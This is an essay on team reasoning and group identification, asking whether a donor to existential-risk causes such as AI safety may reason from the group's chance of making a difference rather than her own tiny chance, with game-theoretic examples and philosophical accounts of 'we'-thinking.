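# Reasoning as "We" About Existential Risk: Group Identification and Assurance

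## One donor's tiny chance and the question "What should we do?"

Team reasoning is a way of deciding what to do as a member of a group. A person works out which combination of actions by the whole group would best serve the group's objective, then does her part. Economists and philosophers developed the idea largely to explain why people cooperate in certain simple games. It also bears on a practical problem about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples include engineered pathogens, asteroids and artificial intelligence (AI).

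One person who gives money or a career to reducing such a risk will almost certainly not affect whether the catastrophe happens, but all the people working on the problem may together make a noticeable difference. So it matters whether and when an individual may reason from the group's chance instead of her own, asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Theories of team reasoning set two main conditions for this. She must identify with the group, which means seeing it as a single unit of agency with a single objective. Some theories also require assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other members identify with the group, reason as members of it and will do their parts.

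### What $10,000 can do

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a donor named Shivani who has $10,000 to give away. The case is adapted from one in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which defends the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future. Shivani could give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets and saves a life for a little over $4,000. Her donation would save about 2.5 lives in expectation. Or she could give it to AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

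The calculation for AI safety starts from a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction within the next 100 years. Suppose that $1 billion of spending would remove one hundredth of that chance. The billion then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is one 100,000th of a billion dollars, so if benefits scale in proportion to spending, her own gift lowers the probability by 1 in 10 billion:

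0.001 × 0.01 × (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.0000000001

These figures are illustrative, and the surveys behind them are old. The 0.1% is a deliberately low reading of a survey published in 2018, in which AI experts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence at 5%. The assumed effect of a billion dollars is a judgement of what is plausible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a larger survey from 2023 again produced a median of 5%, with a mean of 16.2%, among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Neither 5% refers specifically to the next 100 years, so neither can simply replace the 0.1%. Putting 5% into the formula anyway makes both results fifty times larger, at 1 in 200 million for Shivani and 1 in 2,000 for the billion dollars. The billion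 dollars still does 100,000 times as much as her gift, as it would for any starting risk.

A chance of 1 in 10 billion can still seem worth funding to someone who maximizes expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Kosonen calculates that the gift to AI safety beats the bednets if the far future would otherwise contain more than 25 billion people. One cautious estimate is about 12 trillion, assuming that humanity lasts another 87,000 years with a steady population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years. Multiplying 12 trillion by 1 in 10 billion gives 1,200 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from the bednets.

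### Ignoring the chance of making a difference

Many people distrust a calculation in which a minuscule probability outweighs everything else. In Pascal's Mugging, the standard illustration, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promise has some tiny chance of being true, and the stranger can always raise the prize until paying has the higher expected value. One way to refuse is probability discounting, which means treating any probability below some threshold as zero when making practical decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in the eighteenth century, and later writers have suggested thresholds as far apart as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 quadrillion.

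Discounting also gives Shivani a reason to buy bednets. According to what Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument, her chance of making a difference to whether an existential catastrophe occurs is so small that she should ignore it. We can make this precise by sorting the ways the world might turn out by whether her gift matters.

| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Her gift decides the matter | No catastrophe whatever she does |
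|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | about 0.999 |
| Give to AI safety | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| Do nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

If Shivani's threshold is higher than 1 in 10 billion, the middle column drops out. In the remaining columns, giving to AI safety has the same result as doing nothing, while the bednets save lives for certain. The size of the future no longer matters, because it entered the calculation only through the middle column. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may depend on how they treat very small probabilities. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen rates the No Difference Argument as the strongest of three objections to longtermism based on discounting.

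It has a technical weakness, though. Someone who drops improbable states of the world in this way can end up with preferences that run in a circle. Kosonen gives an example with an unrealistically high threshold of 2% and a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe. The bednets save two lives and leave the risk alone. A "pure" AI safety project cuts the risk to 3%. A "mixed" project cuts it to 4% and saves one life now. Shivani compares the options two at a time:

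- The pure project beats the bednets, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count.
- The bednets beat the mixed project, because she ignores a difference of one percentage point and two lives are better than one.
- The mixed project beats the pure one, because she again ignores one percentage point and one life is better than none.

Every option ranks below another. A defender of discounting might avoid this circle by dividing up the possibilities differently, so the thesis adds a broader reply about what happens when many people discount at once.

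### Counting the collective's chance

The philosopher Derek Parfit called cases Each-We Dilemmas when each person does better by a theory's standard but all of them together do worse by that standard. Discounting produces such cases. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that many defence systems together would very probably stop, although each system alone has a negligible chance of hitting it. If trying is a small burden for each operator, every operator who discounts will choose not to try.

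To escape this problem, a person who discounts small probabilities has to look beyond her own chance of making a difference. Kosonen proposes Collective Difference-Making, the principle that a person should look at what others are choosing too, and ask whether all of them together have more than a negligible chance of changing the outcome. This could mean that each person should pick a threshold low enough that Each-We Dilemmas do not arise. It could also mean that each should reason as if she faced everybody's choices herself, one after another, so that nobody discounts when the total probability is above the threshold. On either reading, Shivani should consider the 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars would buy, which Kosonen thinks is plausibly large enough to count.

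Kosonen then argues that longtermism survives whether or not Collective Difference-Making is a sound principle. If it is sound, the No Difference Argument fails, because Shivani and the others together have a chance worth counting. If it is unsound, discounting leads whole groups into avoidable disasters, which is a reason to give up discounting. Kosonen can therefore leave the details of the principle open. But those details matter to a donor who is inclined to discount, because they determine whether she may rely on the principle.

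Two of the open questions are especially important. The first is who belongs to the collective. Adding up anyone's chances requires knowing whose choices count, and Kosonen wonders about small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI systems. The collective might include everyone whose decisions resemble the donor's closely enough for the donor's choice to be evidence of theirs, or it might include only those engaged in a common endeavour with the donor. One example in the interview of a collective that could make a non-negligible difference is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

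The other question is what the rest of the collective must do. Perhaps enough people only need to face similar choices with tiny probabilities. Or perhaps enough of them must also refrain from discounting those probabilities, in which case Shivani's reason to give depends on how other donors think. Kosonen raises both possibilities and does not choose between them.

Kosonen does not use the term team reasoning, but that theory's two conditions can be applied to these questions and match them closely. Group identification answers the question of who belongs to the relevant collective, namely the people whom the donor thinks of as forming a single agent with her. This group is narrower than the set of people who happen to face similar decisions, and closer to the idea of a common endeavour. Assurance corresponds to the question about other people's discounting, except that Kosonen asks what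 the others must in fact do, whereas assurance concerns what a person has good reason to believe they will do. The donor has to rely on belief because she must choose before she can observe most of the others.

### Two games that need a "we"

The case for team reasoning rests on two games, each with two players who choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The tables below use the numbers from Gold's *Team Reasoning*. In each cell, the first number is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's. A payoff measures how well the outcome meets that player's goals.

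In Hi-Lo, the players gain only if they match, and one match is better for both than the other.

| Hi-Lo | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone who sees this table thinks that both players should choose high, and in experiments the great majority do. Standard game theory cannot explain why. In that theory, a rational player chooses whatever gives her the highest expected payoff, given her beliefs about the other player. If Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will choose high with probability p, then high is worth 2p to her and low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose high whenever p is greater than one third. But the theory supplies no value for p. Player 2 is rational too, so her choice depends on what she expects Player 1 to do, which depends on what she thinks Player 1 expects, and so on without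 end. Both (high, high) and (low, low) are Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The theory therefore gives only a conditional answer to "What should I do?", which is to do whatever the other player is going to do.

One can predict that people will choose high by supposing that they are less than perfectly rational and tend toward the bigger number. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, find it unsatisfactory to explain such an obviously simple choice by failures of rationality.

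The Prisoner's Dilemma is the other game.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here "What should I do?" has a definite answer, which is to defect. By defecting, Player 1 gets 4 instead of 3 if Player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Player 2 defects. The same holds for Player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In practice, when people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically between 40 and 50 per cent cooperate. Gold and Sugden note that ordinary people are similarly divided about which choice is rational.

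In Shivani's predicament, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each person follows a rule that seems right for her, and the group ends up worse off. But the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas Kosonen points out that an Each-We Dilemma can arise even among people who are impartial and altruistic and accept the same moral theory. Sometimes a shared goal is enough to prevent the worse outcome. If both players of the game above cared only about the average of their two payoffs, each would cooperate without knowing anything about the other, because cooperating would raise the average from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperated and from 1 to 2 if the other didn't.

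Gold and Sugden reach a less comfortable result with different numbers. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Gold and Sugden then suppose that each player wants only to maximize the average of the two payoffs.

| Both want the highest average | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
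|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

The result is a variant of Hi-Lo. A player who expects the other to defect does more good by defecting, since 6 is better than 5. Two perfect altruists who each ask "What should I do?" have the same objective, but each still treats the other's choice as a fact to predict and respond to. They lack a way to choose the pair of actions together.

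### Simple team reasoning

David Hodgson introduced Hi-Lo into the literature in 1967 while arguing that following the best general rules does not reduce to choosing the best individual act. In 1980, Donald Regan proposed that each person ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences possible, given what the non-cooperators do. In 1989, Susan Hurley argued that people should ask which of the possible units of agency ought to act. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach then separately developed full theories of team reasoning, Sugden from 1993 and Bacharach from 1999. Natalie Gold, working first with Christian List and later with Sugden, set out the reasoning as explicit steps from premises to a conclusion.

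In the version that Gold and Sugden call simple team reasoning, S is a group of people and U is the team objective, a numerical measure of how well an outcome serves what the members want as a group. A profile is a list that assigns one action to each member. The individual reasons like this:

1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
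4. It is common knowledge in S that one profile, A, makes U higher than any other profile does.

Therefore, I should do my part of A.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when it is true, everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two people at a table who watch a glass fall between them come close to having common knowledge that it fell, but they wouldn't if they had read about it separately and each was unsure whether the other had.

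In Hi-Lo, the natural choice for U is the payoff that the players share. The pair (high, high) gives 2, and no other pair gives more than 1, so each player concludes that she should choose high. She does not have to predict the other's choice first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4, let U be the average payoff. Mutual cooperation scores 3, one cooperator with one defector scores 2, and mutual defection scores 1, so each player should cooperate. The same reasoning also settles the altruists' version of the game, where the highest average is 8.

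The conclusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma is controversial. The game theorist Ken Binmore has called arguments for cooperation "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He holds that payoffs already include everything that motivates a player, including sympathy and fairness, so a player whose preferences match the table will defect, and one who prefers to cooperate is playing a different game. Gold and Sugden agree that defecting is the only rational choice for a player who regards the game as a problem "for me". But they reject Binmore's assumption that the one who chooses is always an individual. The payoffs in the table record what each player wants to achieve as an individual agent. A player who regards the game as a problem "for us" has a different objective, because a different agent is pursuing it. Hi-Lo supports their argument. The players' interests already coincide in that game, so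 adding sympathy or a dislike of inequality to the payoffs does not solve the puzzle, but changing the unit of agency does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one line of reasoning leads to "I should defect" and another to "We should not both defect", and both seem valid. Gold and Sugden answer that their premises conflict. Reasoning about how to reach a goal presupposes an agent whose goal it is, and a person cannot treat herself as both a separate agent and part of a larger one in the same piece of reasoning. The four steps don't determine which she should be, since they apply only once she and the others already identify with S. If S has only one member, the steps are ordinary individual reasoning.

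The schema can also be applied to Shivani, though neither Kosonen nor Gold and Sugden do this. S might be the donors and researchers who try to reduce existential risk, U the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe, and A the allocation of money and work that maximizes this probability. If all four premises held, Shivani would ask what A assigns to her. She would consider the probability attached to everyone's contributions together, such as the 1 in 100,000 for a billion dollars, and would not separately consider and discount her own 1 in 10 billion. A donor who does not discount small probabilities has less need of this reasoning. The arithmetic gives every $10,000 the same effect whatever others contribute, so she can justify her gift by its expected value alone.

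For the donor who does discount, the premise about identification is the demanding one. Gold and Sugden note that simple team reasoning yields no conclusion unless every member of S identifies with S, so a single donor who regards giving as purely private blocks it for all the others. It may be reasonable to assume that everyone identifies in a two-player game, but not among thousands of donors and researchers, most of whom have never met. That is why Bacharach and others developed versions of the theory for groups in which only some members identify.

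## What it is to identify with a group

Every version of team reasoning starts from group identification, including those in which some members act independently. Gold and Sugden define group identification as thinking of a group one belongs to as a unit of agency, which acts as a single entity to achieve a single objective.

The definition concerns how one person sees a decision. The group needs no name, leader or way of issuing instructions, and its other members need not see the decision as that person does. Gold and Sugden use S for the group that team reasoners identify with and T for the members of S who identify with it. If a donor identified with everyone who works on existential risk but few of them did the same, T would be much smaller than S. The donor might also feel torn between acting for herself and acting for the group, which Gold and Sugden compare to being unsure which of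 two things one wants. She cannot resolve this doubt by reasoning about means, because such reasoning starts from an objective.

People who identify with a group usually also share its goal, call themselves members and intend to help. Some work for an organization that pursues that goal. But a person can do all of this without identifying with the group.

### Wanting the same outcome

Two players can share an objective completely and still fail to cooperate. This can happen in the altruists' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a Hi-Lo game worth 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 otherwise.

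The same numbers could apply to two donors who care only about reducing existential risk. Suppose each can pay for half of a large project or all of a small one. The large project does 8 units of good with full funding and 2 with half, while each small project does 3. The donors achieve 8 if both choose the large project, 6 if both choose small ones, and 5 if they choose differently.

A donor who asks "What should I do?" has to estimate the probability, p, that the other will choose the large project. Her options then have these expected values:

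- Large project: 8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p
- Small project: 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p

The large project is better only if p is above one quarter. If each donor puts p at 0.2, the large project is worth 5.6 and the small one 5.8, so both choose small projects. Together they achieve 6 when they could have achieved 8. Neither is selfish or has miscalculated. Caring more would not help, since doubling the value of every outcome leaves the threshold at one quarter.

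A donor who identifies with the pair compares combinations of choices. Both choosing the large project is worth 8, more than any other combination, so she pays for her half. Her objective is the same as before, but she now treats the pair as the agent. Gold and Sugden call this an agency transformation, in contrast to a payoff transformation, which changes what each individual wants. Bacharach distinguished a team reasoner from a team benefactor, who wants the best for her team but reasons as an individual. According to Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, Bacharach proved that the best plan for a team is always an equilibrium among benefactors. But benefactors can also settle into an equilibrium that is worse for the team, such as the two small projects.

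Subtler changes to the payoffs have the same problem. In the economist Matthew Rabin's theory, people like to benefit those who mean to benefit them. But when both players in Hi-Lo choose low, each is already doing the best they can for the other, given the other's choice, so wanting to return kindness gives neither a reason to switch.

Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, accepts the distinction between benefactors and team reasoners but denies that it threatens game theory. If two prisoners form a single agent that can pick any of the four combinations of choices, that agent is playing a different game and doesn't face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden can accept this, since they also distinguish the problem "for us" from the problem "for me" in their reply to Binmore.

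### Carrying the group's label

Psychologists use "social identity" for the part of a person's self-concept that comes from belonging to groups. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists nationality, religion, sports teams and workgroups as examples, and adds that a shared identity can give people a sense of belonging and purpose. Having a social identity involves more than accepting a label, but less than identification in Gold and Sugden's sense. A philosopher may be proud to be one and favour other philosophers without ever supposing that philosophers act together to achieve anything.

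Salice and Miyazono (2019), in *Being one of us*, explain why believing "I am a member" is not enough to identify with a group. A belief describes how things are, and it moves a person to act only when she also has a desire or intention. If her intention is "I intend that we succeed", she is a team benefactor. If it is "we intend to succeed", she must already be able to take the group's perspective, and believing she is a member does not give her that ability.

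In their own view, identification combines a change in how a person understands herself with the adoption of the group's perspective. They liken the new self-understanding to the waggle dance of honeybees, which both represents where the flowers are and sends other bees there. Seeing oneself as "one of us" would likewise both describe a fact and prompt action.

Evidence from child development suggests that the two processes can occur separately. Children begin to act jointly at 18 to 24 months, but clear signs that they judge things from a group's perspective appear later. One such sign is condemning disloyalty by a fellow member more than the same behaviour by an outsider, which appears in early forms at about three and in mature forms at about eight. Salice and Miyazono admit that younger children may take a group's perspective without showing it in this way. Team reasoning requires this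 perspective, because without it nobody can ask what "we" should do. A sense of membership may still affect whether a person acts on the answer.

### Intending to contribute

A donor might intend her gift as a contribution to something that many people are doing together. The philosopher Christopher Kutz calls an intention to do one's part in achieving a collective end a participatory intention. Shared intention, on Michael Bratman's account, requires more. When two people share an intention to paint a house, each intends that they paint it, partly because of the other's intention, and through plans that mesh. One may buy the paint while the other cleans the walls, and each adjusts to what the other does.

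Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, doubt that having intentions that fit together is enough to distinguish cooperation from other behavior. Their example is the game Hawk-Dove, in which two people want the same resource. A dove offers to share and backs down if challenged, while a hawk demands everything and is ready to fight.

| Hawk-Dove | Player 2: dove | Player 2: hawk |
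|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose that by long custom whoever is Player 1 plays hawk and whoever is Player 2 plays dove. Each intends his own action, correctly expects the other's, and knows that the other expects his. Their intentions fit together, but one player is giving way to the other. Bratman excludes such cases by requiring the participants to respond to each other as they act and to be willing, in at least some circumstances, to help each other with new problems. Gold and Sugden object that these conditions rely on an intuitive idea of cooperation that the analysis was meant to explain. They propose counting an intention as collective when it results from team reasoning.

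Petersson reaches a similar conclusion about Bratman by a different argument. A person who intends "that we paint the house" has the group in mind, but she is still asking "What should I do for us?" To answer that question in the donors' game above, she again has to guess p. Petersson does not criticize Bratman for this, as Bratman never claimed that shared intentions would solve Hi-Lo.

The difference in reasoning may not show up in behaviour. Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, argues that team reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain type of we-intention that a person forms from her individual standpoint. If so, team reasoning departs less from standard theory than its defenders suppose, and nobody can tell from a donation alone whether the donor identified with a group. Gold and Sugden already grant that team reasoning and individual reasoning with suitable beliefs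 can produce the same behaviour. This objection does not refute their definition, which separates people by how they reach a decision, but it does make the definition harder to test.

Accounts also differ on where the group appears in a team reasoner's thinking. Petersson holds that the group belongs to the perspective from which the reasoner forms an intention and need not be part of what she intends. Someone who has just phoned home and says "it is raining" may be talking about the weather there, although she names no place. Her point of view determines which place counts. Similarly, my intention to turn a page succeeds only if I turn it, even if I am thinking about the page and not about myself. An intention formed from a group's perspective succeeds only if the group acts, although it exists in one person's mind. On this account a team reasoner does not need an explicit idea of the group,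 whereas Gold and Sugden require her to conceive of it as a unit of agency.

Critics point out that people can be wrong about who "we" are, which seems to show that the group must be part of what they think. Petersson replies in a later article that intentions about "I" and "we" are alike in several respects relevant to such mistakes. Olle Blomberg's *Team Reasoning, Mode, and Content* (2023) rejects Petersson's claim that team reasoning rules out accounts that place the group in the content of the intention. Elsewhere, Blomberg questions the picture of a single agent. He argues that an account better captures the cooperative character of joint action if it describes people as acting as though to achieve the goal of one properly functioning body of which they would be parts. These disagreements don't affect the distinction between benefactors and team reasoners, because a donor who asks only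 how she can best help the group is still a benefactor, wherever the group figures in her thoughts.

### Belonging to an organized body

A charity or a company can be an agent in a more literal sense. Vogel (2020), in *Saying "We" rather than "I"*, sets out Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, which distinguishes groups from loose collections such as the passengers on a bus. A group keeps its identity when its members change. It becomes a group agent if it also forms a view of how things are, has aims for how they should be, and can act when the two don't match.

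An organized group needs a procedure for forming its views, and those views can differ from what most members think. Salice and Miyazono adapt an example from List and Pettit in which a committee of three votes by majority on whether to raise taxes, whether to cut spending, and whether to do at least one of these.

| | Raise taxes | Cut spending | Do at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | no | yes |
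| Member 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

The majority wants to do at least one of two things but rejects each one. To be consistent, the committee has to depart from the majority somewhere, perhaps by doing neither. Members 1 and 2 may then have to carry out a decision they oppose. Salice and Miyazono think a member can do this by taking the committee's perspective and seeing what is rational for it, while still disagreeing. She could also do it just because it is her job. So a person can act for an organized group agent without thinking of herself as part of it.

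Identification does not need an organization either. The two players in Hi-Lo have no constitution and cannot talk, yet each can think of the pair as a single agent. The existential risk community, made up of the donors, researchers and organizations that try to reduce existential risk, is also not an organized body, though it contains many. A donor who identifies with it has no official decision to consult, so she must work out for herself which combination of actions would be best.

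### How people come to think as "we"

Bacharach explained identification by framing. A frame is the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation, and she can reason as a team member only if "we" is one of them. He proposed that people tend to adopt a frame that includes "we" when they see that they have common interests and depend on one another to realize them. Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma both meet these conditions, since in each game the players can end up at an equilibrium even though another pair of actions would be better for both.

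The Prisoner's Dilemma also gives players a reason to distrust each other. Suppose each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. A player who compares joint cooperation with joint defection sees a common interest, but one who looks at the outcomes where only one defects sees that the other could take 10 and leave her with nothing. Bacharach thought that this fear of being double-crossed might inhibit identification, and compared the game to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Donors who care only about the total good they do have less to fear, because neither can gain by letting the other down. Fear of betrayal is more likely among people who also compete for funding, jobs or credit.

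Bacharach used "affiliation" for the psychological process by which someone thinking about a group comes to think of it as "us". A person can notice a group without identifying with it. Gold illustrates the steps with a shopper choosing fruit. She may not notice where an orange was grown, or she may notice and not care. In the 1980s, many people cared whether their oranges came from South Africa. Even a shopper who thinks the origin matters may fail to act on it. Similarly, a donor could never think of other donors as a group. She could also think of them as a group but see no bearing on her own choice, or see the bearing and still reason as an individual.

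Unlike Bacharach, who bases group identification on perception, Margaret Gilbert starts from commitment. In Gold and Sugden's summary, people form what she calls a plural subject by openly exchanging commitments, which obliges each of them to uphold the group's attitudes. Gilbert regards this obligation as part of the commitment itself, not a further moral rule. Gold and Sugden suggest that her view can support team reasoning if identifying with a group means making such a commitment. A member's reason for doing her part is then that she has committed herself to it. If everyone keeps her word, it is also natural to assume that S and T are the same people.

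When someone asks "Would you like to dance?", Gilbert would see the first step toward a shared commitment, while Bacharach would say the question may lead the other person to see the situation as one for "us". This difference matters a great deal for scattered donors, because a donor can come to see a problem as "ours" while alone, but she cannot exchange commitments with people she has never contacted.

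On Sugden's theory, a team reasoner identifies with the group and acknowledges an objective as the group's. Acknowledging an objective is weaker than wanting it. She is ready to do her part in joint action toward it, but need not pursue it if the others do not reciprocate. Gold quotes Sugden's remark that to see oneself as a member of a team, "one must have some confidence" that the others see themselves as members too. So for Sugden, identifying with a group already involves some assurance about its other members.

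Sugden also holds that a group's objective should serve the advantage of every member, so that nobody ends up worse off by her own standards. Bacharach imposed no such limit, and thought that identification might explain why some people give their lives for nationalist movements. On Sugden's terms, a donor who values humanity's survival far more than her money could accept a costly plan if she expected it to work. But a researcher might be unable to accept the best plan on those terms if it required her to leave a field she loves.

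Hindriks (2012), in *Team reasoning and group identification*, argues that both theories fit badly with research in social psychology. He says that people identify with a group when a social category is salient, meaning that a shared classification stands out strongly at the time, and not when they perceive a conflict between individual and collective interests, as he takes Bacharach to claim. Against Sugden, he argues that people come to trust fellow members because they all know that they belong to the same group, not because of evidence about how the others have behaved.

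Bacharach has a partial defence. He expected Hi-Lo to prompt the "we" frame more reliably than the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the players of Hi-Lo have no conflict of interests. Salice and Miyazono also report that he listed membership of the same social category among the cues for identification, along with common interests, a shared fate, a rival group and the word "we". That leaves Hindriks with the more modest claim that social categories matter more than these theories have allowed.

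Experiments give some support to the link between identification and coordination. In two studies reported in *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) measured group identity with the Inclusion of Other in Self scale and found that it was related to success in games where players have to match each other's choices. The studies do not show which cue produces identification. Andrew Colman and Gold had already suggested how team reasoning could fit into psychologists' theories of group identification, which would narrow the gap that Hindriks describes.

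### Three invented cases

Suppose a donor in Oslo and a donor in Perth have identical values but have never heard of each other. Each gives to whatever she thinks will most reduce existential risk. They want the same outcome, but that does not make them a team. If they faced the choice between large and small projects described above, neither would know there was another donor's choice to match.

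The two donors could identify with the same group without meeting. The donor in Oslo might think of everyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe as one agent, and ask what they should fund together. That group includes the donor in Perth, whether or not she knows it. On Bacharach's account, this could be enough. Sugden would also want a donor to have some reason to think that the others see themselves as members. On Gilbert's account, the two donors cannot form a plural subject until they have exchanged commitments in some way.

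Another example is a researcher at an AI company who works on preventing catastrophes but rejects every label. She says she is not an effective altruist and does not belong to any safety community. Yet when she chooses a project, she asks how everyone working on the problem should divide it up, and then does her part. By Gold and Sugden's definition, she identifies with the group. If Hindriks is right, people who avoid labels may be less likely to identify with the group, although "people working on this problem" could be a salient category for her even without a name she accepts.

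If the "we" in her reasoning is the company that employs her, she may identify with it and regard researchers elsewhere as rivals, even though they share her aim. She could also carry out the company's plans without identifying with any group. To know which group she identifies with, if any, we would have to know whose combination of actions she is trying to choose.

The last case is a man who calls himself a member of the existential risk community, goes to its conferences and says "we" when he talks about its work. Before each gift, he predicts what everyone else will fund, treats that as fixed, and gives where his own money will add most. Although he calls himself a member and shares the community's objective, he reasons as a team benefactor. If he also ignores small probabilities, he will ignore his own tiny chance of making a difference, which saying "we" does not increase.

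His solitary calculations do not settle the matter, though. Suppose he had first asked how the whole community should allocate its money, and had concluded that each donor should look for gaps the others have left. These calculations would then be his part of a collective plan. If he came to believe that another rule would work better for everyone together, provided most donors followed it, then as a team reasoner he would have a reason to adopt that rule as his part of the best combination, whereas as a benefactor he would first have to predict whether enough others would follow it.

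## Whether identification can be chosen or required

The man who calls himself a member but calculates alone might give differently if he thought of the existential risk community as one agent. Whether he has any reason to think of it that way is a separate question. The following argument implies that team reasoning cannot give him one:

1. Team reasoning gives a person a reason to do her part only if she identifies with the group.
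2. Identification is a psychological event, not a conclusion that people reach by reasoning.
3. Therefore, team reasoning gives an unaffiliated donor no reason to start thinking of the community as "we".

If the argument is sound, the theory may describe how some donors think. But it doesn't give a donor who ignores her own tiny chance of making a difference any reason to consider the group's chance instead.

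### Reasons that do not depend on identifying

The first premise is true by design, because Gold and Sugden's schema applies only to people who already identify with the group. Someone who does not identify with it may have other reasons to donate, such as the expected value of her donation.

The philosopher Christopher Woodard thinks that some of these other reasons come from what a group could do. According to Schwenkenbecher's *Collective Moral Obligations* (2019), he holds that if a group could carry out the whole of a good pattern of action, each member has a reason to perform her part because it belongs to the pattern, even if her act does not make the pattern more likely. She has this reason even if nobody else is willing to cooperate, although other people's willingness affects how strong it is. Woodard applies the idea to voting, where a citizen's reason to vote is that her vote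 is part of electing the government, not that it causes the result.

If Woodard is right, a donor could have a reason to join a collective effort before she identifies with anyone. But the donor who needs convincing believes that her reasons depend only on the difference she makes herself, so she will reject his view.

### Choosing to think as "we"

Bacharach accepted the second premise. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain that on his theory a person always evaluates her options through a frame she already has, so she can never compare the "I" and "we" frames and pick the better one.

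Experiments fit the idea that circumstances bring about identification. Researchers have induced it by drawing on a community that people already share, by giving them a common fate, and by letting them talk face to face. But a close relationship doesn't guarantee team reasoning. When Thom and colleagues had people play coordination games in a laboratory, 46.4% of those paired with strangers played a team reasoning strategy, compared with 20.6% of those paired with friends. The friends may have used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices.

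People can still influence some things that they cannot directly choose. Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, contrast two cases. Someone who remembers a shameful act at a party twenty years ago cannot decide whether it feels recent or distant, but someone who knows both ways of seeing the duck-rabbit drawing can easily switch between them. If identification resembles the drawing, a donor could bring it about indirectly, perhaps by spending time with other people who work on the problem, though she would still need a reason to do so.

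Sugden rejects the second premise, since he thinks people can choose to reason as a team when they all stand to benefit. According to Gold and Colman, though, he doesn't think rationality requires them to. Goals always belong to some agent, so nobody can assess the choice as a means to a goal without first settling whose goal it is. On Sugden's view, an unaffiliated donor may start to reason as "we", but she makes no mistake if she doesn't.

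In *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, Anderson (2001) ties rationality more closely to identity through what Anderson calls the Priority of Identity to Rational Principle: a person has to settle who she is before she can tell which principle of choice is rational for her. People in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma can think as a collective agent and see their actions as jointly advancing a desirable goal. This could make team reasoning rational for a researcher who already regards her place in the community as part of who she is, even if she approached a particular decision as an individual. It gives an unaffiliated donor less reason to use team reasoning, because she would first need a reason to take on the identity.

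### Why a proof is unlikely

Hurley made the most direct attempt to find a reason to identify with a group. She argued that a theory of rational choice should specify which of the possible units of agency ought to act. If an individual sees that her group could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could bring about alone, she seems to have a reason to join in. Gold and Colman consider two ways to develop this argument and find that neither proves that identifying with the group is rational.

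One way to choose whether to identify with a group is to judge the options by the individual's own goals. But if both individuals and groups can be agents, we need a reason to give the individual's goals priority. The fact that individuals do the choosing does not settle whose goals count. Strictly speaking, the one who chooses is a person at a particular moment, and her preferences can change. A smoker may want to quit every morning and want a cigarette every evening. Most people think that the interests of the whole person matter more than those of the person at that moment. An account of what makes a life worthwhile might settle whose goals count, but that would be a theory of ethics, whereas instrumental rationality concerns only how to achieve the goals one has.

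The other way is to judge the options from a standpoint that belongs to no particular agent. Utilitarianism offers one, because it ranks outcomes by their total good. In Regan's theory, such a standpoint determines who should cooperate. But this helps only people who have already adopted moral goals, and philosophers since Plato have failed to show that every rational person must adopt them. Gold and Colman also cite Nicholas Bardsley's objection that a person who wonders "Should I ask what I am to do, or what we are to do?" has already taken the first-person singular point of view.

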